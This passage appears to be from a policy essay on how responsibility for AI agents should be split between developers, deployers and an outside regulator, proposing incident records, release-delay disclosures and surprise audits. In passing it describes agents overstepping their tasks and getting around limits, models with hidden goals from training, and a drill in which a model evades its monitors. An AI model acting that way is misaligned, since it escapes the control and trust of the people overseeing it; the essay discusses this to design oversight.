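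Deployers also affect how agents behave. Tests by Qu and colleagues showed that the same model can overstep its task far more often in one product than in another. Whoever chooses the product and its permissions therefore has a large effect on the agent's behavior, at least on how often it oversteps through ordinary carelessness.

A deployer can pass all four tests for its own installation. A shop that uses an AI agent to handle refunds can make one employee responsible for it, run sample refunds every month, let that employee switch the agent off, and have the employee report faults to the owner and the supplier. The shop can't do the same for the underlying model, because it has no way to find out whether training gave the model a hidden goal, and switching off its own agent leaves thousands of copies running elsewhere.

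"Part-owner" is a fair description if it means responsibility for an agent's permissions and for stopping it locally, but not if a supplier uses it to make customers answer for faults they had no means of finding. The division that best fits the four tests would make developers responsible for the model and deployers responsible for what they let it do, with an outside body able to inspect the developer's work and stop it. That outside oversight is mostly missing. If it were added, a slow or poorly informed regulator could delay useful models, including ones that help with safety research.

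### Evidence that would change the answer

Responsibility depends largely on whether developers can find dangerous behaviour before anyone else uses the model. Researchers could collect 100 cases in which agents got around limits at companies that deployed them, then try to reproduce each case with the developer's standard tests. If 90 of them recurred, better testing by developers could prevent most such cases, and deployers would have little to add. If only 20 did, the behaviour would depend heavily on each deployer's tools and permissions, and deployers would have to do much of the testing.

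A public record of incidents would also help show who should be responsible, if it included who noticed each problem, who stopped it and how long that took. If developers usually noticed first and stopped the system before it affected anyone else, that would suggest that making them responsible is enough. The case for sharing responsibility more widely would be stronger if customers, cloud platforms or victims often had to report the problem. The record would need to include near misses, because severe losses of control may be too rare to count and too damaging to learn from afterwards.

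Developers could also publish how many releases they delayed, restricted or cancelled because of loss-of-control risk, and who insisted on it, to show how often objections change decisions. A company with no such cases might have very safe models, or its safety officer might have no real power. Examples of the officer's objections prevailing when a delay was expensive would be good evidence of authority. Cases where the officer lost would also be informative, particularly if the board heard about them.

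The Annex's pilot audits could test the same thing directly. With senior managers' agreement, an assessor could tell a developer, a cloud platform and a deployer that a model they all use has begun to evade its monitors, without telling the staff on duty that this is an exercise. The assessor would record how long it took for someone with the authority to stop the model to do so, and how many people before then said that stopping it was someone else's responsibility.
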